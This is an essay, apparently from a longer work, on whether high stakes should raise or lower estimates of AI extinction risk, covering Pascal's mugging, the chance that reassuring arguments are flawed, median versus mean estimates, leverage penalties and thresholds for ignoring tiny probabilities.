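He also warned that behaviour is a poor guide to belief when a lot is at stake. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the ice on a lake will hold should be glad to bet $1 on it at even odds. If they have moderate means, they might reasonably refuse to bet $1,000 at the same odds, even though they are just as sure the ice will hold.

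Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and has therefore made a value judgment. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to put the probability of AI extinction at 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. If she thinks underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it, Rudner's reasoning suggests that she should require less evidence before settling on 1 per cent. Critics accuse longtermists of doing this, but on Rudner's view it would be good scientific practice.

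Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among the most serious to his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. But it is hard to see why having a credence should require accepting a statement about that credence. A person can be more confident of rain than of snow without having an opinion about how confident she is. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel considers an idealised scientist who reasons by Bayes' rule, and argues that the consequences of mistakes do not force even this "perfect scientist" to make value judgments.

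People who advise governments are in a more complicated position because they have to choose what to say. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for deep practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgments. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends Jeffrey's ideal for a limited range of cases, where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and the reported probabilities are unlikely to be manipulated or misunderstood. Estimates of AI extinction fall far outside that range, because different methods can give answers that are orders of magnitude apart and the public may hear 0.1 per cent as "never". A forecaster whose credence is 0.1 per cent, and who expects to be misheard in this way, has a motive to say 1 per cent. If she did, the stakes would have raised her reported probability tenfold without changing her credence.

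The case for separating stakes from probability is therefore much stronger for credences than for published numbers. Even for credences, not all philosophers accept the separation. Some hold that practical stakes can affect what a person is justified in believing, and a few extend this to degrees of belief.

### Large stakes with ordinary probabilities

If stakes can't show that a probability is high, they can't show that it is low either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, complained in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that people dismiss a gamble as a form of Pascal's wager because it has a big payoff. He pointed out that the wager fails because the God in question is extremely improbable and other possible gods would punish the same belief, not because the payoff is big. A gamble can have an enormous payoff without either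 fault.

He had noticed the mistake in discussions of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. An advocate says cryonics could give someone a thousand more years of life, and the listener says "Pascal's wager" without asking how likely it is to work. The listener may be right that it almost certainly won't work, but the reason would have to come from biology or from the prospects of the companies that store the bodies. Similarly, the claim that extinction would mean the loss of 10^52 lives gives a critic no evidence about whether AI will cause it.

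Yudkowsky also rejects arguments that rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact, at least when deciding which large projects humanity should take on. If one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the fate of the world, he expects another to have a larger chance, and thinks the money should go to that one. He considers it bad form to tell an opponent that the probability can be as small as they like, because then nothing they discover about the world could change the conclusion. He says he is usually willing to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1 per cent when making plans, but considers 10 per cent much too high to ignore. He accepts that a $100 donation can be worth making even though it changes a project's chance of success only minutely, provided the whole project has a reasonable chance.

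Anyone who follows this rule has to defend a probability of ordinary size, which is much of what Thorstad asks for. But the rule could also encourage people to inflate their estimates. Someone who wants to work on AI risk needs a probability well above 0.1 per cent under Yudkowsky's rule, and so has a reason to overestimate it, whereas one in a billion is enough under Bostrom's multiplication.

High stakes can also tempt people to lower their estimates. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote, and said ten per cent when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him that chance of dying from pneumonia. He disputed Fermi's suggestion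 that a risk of that size could be ignored, but not the number itself.

Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had seen this reply coming, he would have said 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, to avoid it. This is a guess, and Fermi was famously good at estimating, but the behaviour Yudkowsky imagines resembles Gowers's reluctance to find out how large the risk from AI is. Yudkowsky also thinks ten per cent was too low given the physics known at the time. Fermi's own team produced a chain reaction in 1942.

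Rabi's objection is close to a general rule that the philosopher Huw Price proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests accepting no more risk than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly 1 in 10 million.

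This figure is a threshold for action, like the 1 in 10,000 for the house. Price doesn't use it to estimate the danger from AI, for which he relies on the leading AI scientists who are worried. He sets aside the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities these scientists give are far from tiny.

He does infer that people who want to set the danger aside have a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, and that we should be sceptical of overly dismissive experts. This is reasonable if an expert says the risk is 1 in 1,000 and that governments should therefore ignore it, because that risk is ten thousand times Price's limit. But another expert might say the risk is 1 in 1,000 and leave the decision to governments. The stakes give us no reason to doubt that expert's number, but an audience that has just learned to distrust "dismissive" people could easily doubt it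 anyway.

The case for acting on AI risk doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Gowers calculated in October 2026 that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medallist who is founding the institute that Gowers advises, thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than mathematicians could, at least in the short term.

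If the calculation leaves out future generations, however, the size of the probability becomes very important again. If the risk is 10 per cent and the mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, they save about 800,000 lives in expectation. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would save about 8,000, and bednets could save as many for $32 million. Gowers doesn't estimate the probability, but anyone using his calculation to decide how much to spend will need an estimate.

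### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Defenders also have a reason for avoiding very low probabilities that doesn't depend on stakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors could have made a mistake, so one in a billion is only the probability if their argument is sound. The reader has to allow for both possibilities:

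P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × p + P(flawed) × q

Here p is the probability in the report, and q is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose the reader is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound and sets q at 1 in 1,000. Then

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5.

The reader should believe the probability is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and the probability of catastrophe is still just over one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, an error in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

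Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Even when a calculation is correct, the model behind it may leave out something important, or the theory behind the model may be wrong.

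A flaw could also mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims, and Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when an estimate is already one in a billion, almost any other probability is higher, so allowing for mistakes raises the estimate. For the same reason, it lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone may concede a 10 per cent chance that the argument for this is flawed, in which case the probability would be only 20 per cent. The overall figure is then about 91 per cent. Estimates in the middle hardly move, and Ord and colleagues mention a change from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

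This is a strong reply to anyone who confidently puts the probability of AI extinction at 10^-15. An argument would have to be extraordinarily reliable to justify that figure, and no argument about the effects of future technology is that reliable. Chappell cites the same work when he advises against ruling out high-stakes possibilities. The reply doesn't help much in a dispute over whether the probability is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, because neither figure is small enough for a 1 per cent chance of error to overwhelm it.

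The result depends heavily on q, which Ord and colleagues say is generally even harder to evaluate than the chance of a flaw. In the table, the report's estimate is still one in a billion, and the reader still allows a 1 per cent chance that the report is flawed.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed (q) | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1 in 100,000 |
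| 1 in a million | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Finding a mistake in an argument that something is safe returns us to what we would have thought without the argument. It doesn't show that the thing is dangerous. If a chemist's proof that a new toothpaste can't end the world contained an error, we should still be almost certain that the toothpaste can't. Thorstad's future of compulsory Christmas carols likewise remains absurd even if his reasons for calling it absurd are badly put. Someone who sets q at 1 in 1,000 for every catastrophe they can describe, and then reports that no probability can be lower than 1 in 100,000, has assumed that lower limit.

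A high q is easier to defend for AI than for toothpaste, because many people who understand the technology are worried about it. Suppose a sceptic is 90 per cent sure of her argument that the risk is negligible, and would otherwise defer to colleagues who put it at 10 per cent. Her overall probability should then be about 1 per cent. That figure follows from her doubt about her own argument, not from politeness or from picking the smallest number that came to mind. But if she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that those colleagues are selected for their faith in AI's power, she should use a lower q. If q is 1 per cent instead of 10, her overall probability falls to 0.1 per cent.

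### Medians and means

Uncertainty about a small probability can raise it even when nobody has offered a flawed argument. Imagine someone whose median estimate for AI extinction is 0.1 per cent, meaning she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be above or below that. She admits that she could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Suppose for simplicity that she gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. She should then state the average of the three, 0.37 per cent. This is higher than her median because 1 per cent is 0.9 percentage points above the median, while 0.01 per cent is only 0.09 points below it.

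A more realistic version uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. She then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the right figure lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and a small chance that it lies far outside. For a curve of this shape,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here ln 10, or about 2.3. The mean is about 14 times the median, or 1.4 per cent. The curve extends past 100 per cent, which no probability can do, and counting everything above that as 100 per cent brings the mean down to about 1.2 per cent.

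So a person whose best guess is 0.1 per cent should state a probability of about 1.2 per cent, even without considering the stakes. Some disputes over inflated numbers could arise because one person is giving a median and the other a mean. A critic who hears someone say "probably around one in a thousand" and later "about 1 per cent" might wrongly suspect dishonesty.

The mean depends most on the part of the curve that people know least about. More than half of the 1.2 per cent comes from a chance of about 1 in 44 that the right figure is above 10 per cent. The mean also depends heavily on the assumed spread. With the same median, it is only 0.19 per cent if the spread is half an order of magnitude, but about 10 per cent if the spread is two orders. Someone could therefore multiply her estimate by eight or nine just by saying she is less certain. But the wider curve also implies about a 7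 per cent chance that the right figure is 100 per cent, and few people whose best guess is one in a thousand would agree to that.

An ordinary amount of uncertainty also cannot turn a minuscule probability into a substantial one. If her median were one in a million and her spread one order of magnitude, her mean would be about 14 in a million. To raise that to 1 per cent, she would need evidence about AI or an argument for a much wider spread.

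### Keeping the two apart in practice

Decision theory is about how people should combine probabilities with stakes, so a defender who answers the critics by explaining expected value hasn't shown that longtermists keep the two apart when they form their beliefs. Sober calls it absurd to suppose that scientists are never influenced by their ethical and political values, and longtermists can be influenced in the same way. Experiments on whether people judge severe outcomes more likely are better evidence.

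Jeffrey's solution is also easier to follow when different people do the estimating and the deciding. His scientist may not know whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey. In AI safety, the same person often estimates the probability of extinction, chooses a career because of it and tries to persuade governments to act. That person knows the stakes while making the estimate and has to keep them from affecting it.

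Stakes could bias beliefs even if everyone used them only to decide how to act, because deciding what to investigate is itself an action. It makes sense to spend more time investigating a possible catastrophe than a possible inconvenience. But suppose ten researchers look for ways that AI could kill everyone and one looks for reasons it couldn't. They will probably find more ways than reasons, and a reader who weighs their published arguments fairly will end up too worried.

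A search prompted by high stakes can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Astronomers look for asteroids because an impact would be terrible, and they lower their estimate of the risk each time they search a stretch of sky and find nothing dangerous. A researcher who spends a month trying and failing to devise a plausible route to AI extinction has also learned something reassuring, but is much less likely to write it up.

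## The view that astronomical stakes should lower the probability

A stranger who asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow might do it, but if he promises $20 million, he almost certainly won't. The larger promise deserves less belief because it is larger. Some people think the same is true of claims about the far future, so if someone says 10^52 lives depend on what we do about AI, the size of that number is a reason to doubt the claim.

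### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue about such a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, and doubts that the mugger has that much money.

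The mugger now says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. The mugger offers 10^18 happy days for the wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 − 1, or 99 days. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

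Pascal lowered his credence as the mugger promised more money, but when the mugger offered magic, Pascal agreed to one credence for every possible promise, so the mugger only had to name a big enough number. Lowering the credence slightly for each larger promise would not have saved him. The table shows the expected number of happy days as the promise grows, starting from an offer of 10^16 days at a credence of 10^-16, which is worth the one day Pascal would give up.

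| Happy days promised | Credence stays the same | Credence falls tenfold when the promise grows a hundredfold | Credence falls tenfold when the promise grows tenfold | Credence falls a hundredfold when the promise grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10^22 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 10^36 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 1 | 10^-20 |

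If Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, the mugger can always persuade him by promising more. A bigger promise makes no difference if the credence falls in proportion to the reward. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a proportional rule to limit what a person can lose.

Yudkowsky (2007) invented the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, two years before Bostrom's dialogue, because he was worried about how an AI would reason. His mugger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows are a compact way of writing huge numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. The mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger than either.

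Yudkowsky imagined an AI that preferred simple hypotheses under a standard formal rule, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits therefore starts at about one in a million. His follow-up essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), calculates that 332 bits would lower the probability to about 10^-100, low enough to cancel a promise to save 10^100 lives. But the mugger could promise to save a googolplex of lives, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Cancelling that promise would take more than 10^100 bits, although the number can be defined in one sentence.

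Yudkowsky found Bostrom's version too easy to answer by comparison. He was willing to give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers, which is low enough to justify refusing the offer of 10^18 days.

### When expected value stays finite

Someone who maximises expected value has to consider every possible outcome, including the offers of muggers they haven't met. If the value of an outcome can be any whole number from zero upwards, then

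expected value = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

If the probability of getting at least N is 1/N, the sum of these probabilities grows without limit, because every tenfold increase in N adds roughly 2.3. If the probability is 1/N² instead, the sum approaches about 1.64. For the expected value to be finite, the probability of getting at least N must eventually fall somewhat faster than 1/N. If outcomes can also be terrible, the probabilities of large losses must also fall this fast.

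The condition requires the probability to fall eventually, but it doesn't specify where the fall has to begin. Someone could give a 10 per cent probability to a future of 10^52 people and zero probability to anything larger, and the expected value would still be finite. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky accepts that ordinary hypotheses about a universe of 10^80 atoms don't cause the problem he had in mind. So anyone who wants to penalise claims about 10^52 people needs a further reason.

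### Hanson's leverage penalty

Yudkowsky says the best reason he has heard for this view comes from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of N others, there are N people without this power for each person who has it. So before you know anything about who you are, your chance of being the powerful one is only about 1 in N, even if you are certain that such a person exists. Yudkowsky adds that if ten people share each decision and ten such decisions affect each life, the chance rises to at most 100 in N, which is still tiny when N is astronomical.

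If the chance that you have the power to save N lives is 1/N, then paying the mugger saves about one life in expectation, whatever N is. He therefore can't strengthen his case by promising more lives, and has to produce evidence instead. Suppose the sky splits open as he speaks, and this is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. Your five dollars would then save about a billion lives in expectation, even if he had promised many more.

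The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Saving one life for five dollars is still a bargain, and Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles the price down to a penny. There are also infinitely many possible muggers, and if each adds about one life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, so that most of the muggers' stories count for much less than one life.

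A severe enough penalty can also make a person immune to evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit every observation. Her colleague calculates that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Everyone alive today would then have some influence over whether those people exist. The penalty makes such influence almost infinitely improbable, so the colleague rejects the equations, and no amount of data that a human brain could take in would change his mind. He is plainly mistaken, because whether the equations are true doesn't depend on how important they would make us. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

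Evidence can overcome the penalty if the future is no larger than known physics allows. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of all that life depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^-68. But almost nobody else would have the experiences of someone looking around a room on Earth today, so those experiences are extremely strong evidence of being an early human. Overcoming a prior of 10^-68 takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain a million bits every second.

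This reasoning assumes that our surroundings are what they appear to be. If future civilisations ran 10^20 simulations of early Earth for every real one, most people who thought they were living at the start of history would be wrong. Their expected influence over the future would be far smaller, though it might still be large. Someone who rejects the possibility that we are in such a simulation can accept Hanson's argument, refuse to pay the mugger, and still think that the present generation has great influence.

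### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different remedy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who rely on rough calculations, including people who told him that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best choice at "any imaginable probability of success".

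One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers. To stop a beer with a few enthusiastic reviews from coming top, the site adds ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred gets about 4.88. Karnofsky thinks we should treat estimates of how much good an action does in a similar way. We would start from a prior, meaning what we would expect of such an action before seeing the estimate, and move further from it when the estimate is more reliable.

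Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate is x, with a bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is s. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky:

adjusted estimate = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, with more weight on the more precise figure. Karnofsky takes a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. The adjusted estimate is then 10/(1 + s²), where s is the error in the original estimate. It is 8 if the error is 0.5, 5 if the error is 1, and only about 0.1 if the error is 10.

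Karnofsky assumes that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of X then has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A promise of 10 units is worth about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Exaggerating therefore makes the mugger's offer worth less, as Pascal thought when the offer was in livres.

The result depends on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error were fixed at 1, the adjusted value would always be half the claim, and the mugger could win by promising more. The result also depends on the prior being a bell curve, which falls to about 2 × 10^-22 of its central height ten standard deviations from the mean. Someone who starts with this prior has nearly ruled out astronomical value before seeing any evidence.

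Toby Ord raised this problem in the comments on GiveWell's post. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, since a person who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he denied that the mugger's case calls for a bell curve, even one on a logarithmic scale. If a person's prior gives an action a one in a million chance of being worth 10^12 units and otherwise nothing, its expected value is a million units, and it will stay high unless the evidence counts heavily against the 10^12 outcome.

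Ord was answering Karnofsky, who had complained that Ord's paper on mistaken arguments used a method the post opposed. Karnofsky was objecting to people who guess at a discount and think they have been cautious, such as those who say an estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless and then multiply its huge value by the remaining 0.01 per cent. He thinks the proper discount can be far larger and should depend on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about longtermists who settle on 1 per cent.

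But Karnofsky's prior is about how much good an action does, not how likely an event is. A donation to prevent AI extinction could do less good than its supporters think because they overestimate the danger, the effect of the money or the size of the future. They might also have overlooked some of the long-run benefits of ordinary charity. The formula lowers the estimated value of the donation but doesn't identify which of these mistakes they made. In a later reply to a critic, Karnofsky wrote that nothing in his argument implied an extremely low probability for any particular event. He added that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a cause nor shows that it is a good one.

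### Grilo and Chappell

At the end of 2025, Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, pointed out in the forum comments on Thorstad's essay about the nontrivial probability gambit that preventing extinction this decade doesn't guarantee a long future. An intervention that only postpones the death of ten billion people by one second adds 317 years of human life in total. Richard Yetter Chappell replied that other ways of preventing extinction would extend the future much further, and that the expected value is high because of them.

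Grilo doubts that anything we do now can make an astronomically good future much more likely. He expects an intervention to mainly raise the probability of futures slightly better than extinction. He compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk while its owner is away for ten minutes. The pen could be 180 million kilometres away if it moved at the speed of light, but it is probably still in the house. A longtermist could reply with Thorstad's example of a 34-year-old cancer patient, whom successful treatment would probably give decades of life rather than one extra minute.

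To illustrate his view, Grilo supposed that an intervention's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially with the future's value. If that value is v lives, the gain in expected value is proportional to v × e^-v, which is practically zero for 10^52 lives. But he measured v in single lives, so each additional life cuts the effect by almost two thirds. On that assumption, nobody could appreciably raise the chance that a thousand more people will live, yet governments do so whenever they improve a water supply. If the effect instead shrank by two thirds for every additional 10^52 lives, the shrinkage would reduce the gain from a future of that size by only about two thirds. The result therefore depends on how quickly the effect shrinks, and the exponential formula provides no evidence about that.

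Chappell objected that Grilo was relying on a single model, and asked how confident Grilo should be in it compared with others. Grilo replied that people are bad at choosing how much weight to give each model. He imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60 per cent chose the 2nd, the correct answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average answer would be 45.2. He thinks people notice astronomical stakes but not "the astronomically low weights they imply".

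Chappell recognised that this was close to his own answer to Pascal's mugging, which treats vast stakes as implying a "proportionately negligible probability". He didn't apply that answer to extinction, because he found astronomical stakes much more credible there, and said he had little to add if Grilo didn't share that judgement.

The two cases rest on different evidence, which is a reason to treat them differently. The only evidence for the mugger's number is his word, and he could have named any other number just as easily. Estimates of how many people could live in the future start from the number of stars and how long they will shine, which astronomers measured for other purposes. These measurements show that a large future is physically possible, but not that humans will ever settle other star systems. Grilo's doubts have more force on that point.

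Even if Grilo is right about all of this, the probability of AI extinction stays the same. His example assumes a 10 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years, and he argues that removing that risk might achieve little. His own guess of the risk is about 1 in 10 million, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Why the number of future people says little about AI

Whether AI kills everyone alive depends on what AI systems can do, what goals they pursue, and how well companies and governments control them. Suppose astronomers discovered that no spacecraft could ever reach another star, and that the expected number of future people was therefore 10^14 instead of 10^24. Preventing extinction would be worth ten billion times less. But if the probability of extinction were inversely proportional to the number of future people, we would also have to draw the absurd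 conclusion that AI was ten billion times more likely to kill everyone.

The penalty makes more sense for claims about how large the future will be, or how much one person can affect it. If forecasters give a hurricane a 90 per cent chance of hitting a city, and a stranger offers to turn it back for $10, we should doubt the stranger but not the forecasters. Similarly, someone could put the probability of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and still think a particular donor is very unlikely to prevent it.

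We have ordinary reasons to expect worse disasters to be less likely. Large asteroids are rarer than small ones. Killing every human is harder than killing most, because some people live on remote islands or work in submarines. These are good reasons to give extinction a lower probability than a catastrophe with survivors. But they concern the eight billion people alive now, and would be just as strong if no one else were ever born.

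A penalty on large futures could even make extinction seem more likely. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a 10 per cent probability and a future of 10^24 people the other 90 per cent. She reasons that she would be very unlikely to find herself at the start of such a long history, so she divides the 90 per cent by 10^24. After rescaling the two probabilities to total 100 per cent, she is practically certain that AI will kill everyone. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject. She can avoid the conclusion by leaving both probabilities alone and lowering her confidence that she can affect which future happens.

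One can also discount the stakes and leave the probability unchanged. The physicist Adrian Kent considers this in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which argues for more research into physics beyond quantum theory. One of his reasons is that new kinds of measurement might make computers much more powerful in the medium term, a possibility to which he gives 1 per cent credence. He says the research would be justified even if his credences were a thousand times too high, unless we have to scale down "the effective impact" very substantially because of Pascal's mugging. Dividing the impact by a million lowers the expected value as much as dividing the probability by a million, but Kent could discount the impact and still truthfully tell other physicists that his credence is 1 per cent.

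### What a defender of the penalty can answer

Defenders can accept that the penalty has limits. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, recommends extreme confidence that Pascal's mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that assigning lower priors to claims about huge stakes would still leave some low-probability bets worth taking, and that evidence may count against those priors. A person could start out very sceptical of claims about 10^52 people and become less so as the evidence improved.

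The penalty is also more reasonable when our evidence is what other people say. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that even a mugger with real powers would exaggerate them to get more money, and that a number too large to check gives us no information. If people who warn about AI get more attention by describing a larger loss, the size of the loss is a reason to trust their warnings less. Someone who estimated a 5 per cent chance of extinction mostly because she trusted those people should then lower her estimate. But her reason would be their incentives, so she should also be less trusting of a company that profits from saying its products are safe.

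Doubts about a vast future and doubts about AI can also have a common source. Many of the largest population estimates assume technology that could run enormous numbers of digital minds. Someone who thinks such technology is impossible may also doubt that anyone will build an AI capable of overpowering humanity. That would be a legitimate reason to lower the probability only of routes to extinction that need similar technology, and an AI that helped to design a lethal virus might not need it.

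Finally, Karnofsky's adjustment suggests that people who choose the most important cause by comparing estimates will often choose one they have overestimated. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 per cent, and researchers' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be around 5 per cent. Longtermists who concentrate on that danger because it looks the most probable should expect their estimate to be too high. The same would be true of people who cared only about the present generation, since the number of future people cancels out of the comparison.

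## The view that tiny probabilities may be ignored in decisions

Someone can refuse to give Pascal's mugger a wallet without disputing the odds. She can agree that there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of receiving 10^18 happy days, and ignore that chance when she decides what to do. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton named the rule Nicolausian discounting after him, and defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Because each of us lives only once, we can't expect rare wins to make up for frequent losses, as a gambler who plays millions of times can.

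To apply the rule, a person replaces the real gamble with one in which the improbable outcome has a probability of zero and the other probabilities are scaled up to total 100 per cent. She then maximises expected value as usual, without changing her credence in the improbable outcome.

### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), defines the opposing view, fanaticism, as the claim that any probability of a large enough good, however tiny, is better than the certainty of a smaller good, however great. Suppose one charity will certainly save a life, and another has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a fanatic who maximises expected lives saved gives to it, even though this lets one person die and will almost certainly save no one.

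Few people like this conclusion, but it follows from two claims that most people find obvious. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering new tickets, each of which gives ten times as many years as the last and is 0.1 per cent less likely to work.

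| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99 per cent |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50 per cent |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1 per cent |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks good, yet after 50,000 of them she has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. To avoid that conclusion and keep transitivity, she has to say that at least one trade is bad, and would be bad no matter how many years the devil offered. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity.

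Wilkinson defends fanaticism with a similar argument about saving lives. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a version in which a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10 billion people is better than saving one person for certain, and a 99.9998 per cent chance of saving 10^20 people is better still. Anyone who thinks that saving enough more people can always make up for a slightly lower probability will eventually prefer a nearly zero chance of saving an enormous number of people to saving one person for certain.

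A person who ignores probabilities below one in a million accepts the devil's first 13,808 trades and refuses the next, which would lower her chance from 1.0006 to 0.9996 in a million. She would refuse it even if he offered a googol times as many years instead of ten times. By then the rule has done her little good, because she has only about a one in a million chance of surviving the night. To keep a good chance of living, she would have to stop within the first few hundred trades. That would require a threshold of around 50 per cent, which would give absurd results in ordinary decisions.

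Beckstead and Thomas also show that timidity makes remote events matter in strange ways. Suppose one rescue has a 0.9 in a million chance of saving a billion people, and another has a 0.2 in a million chance of saving ten. The first is obviously better. Suppose also that, whichever rescue we attempt, ten people on a planet 500 light-years away will survive in exactly the circumstances in which the first rescue would work. If we choose the second rescue, the chance that ten people survive somewhere is 1.1 in a million, which is above the threshold. If we choose the first, the chance that a billion and ten survive is 0.9 in a million, which is below it. Someone who applies the threshold to the total number of survivors must therefore choose the second rescue, because of distant people she can't affect.

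### Where to put the threshold

Proposals for ignoring tiny probabilities differ enormously, and the St Petersburg game is a convenient way to compare them. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The chance of needing n flips is 1 in 2^n, so each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected winnings. Because n has no limit, the expected winnings are infinite, although half of all players win only $2. Ignoring improbable outcomes makes the value of the game finite.

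| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Value of the St Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Borel | 1 in a million | $19 |
| Monton | 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

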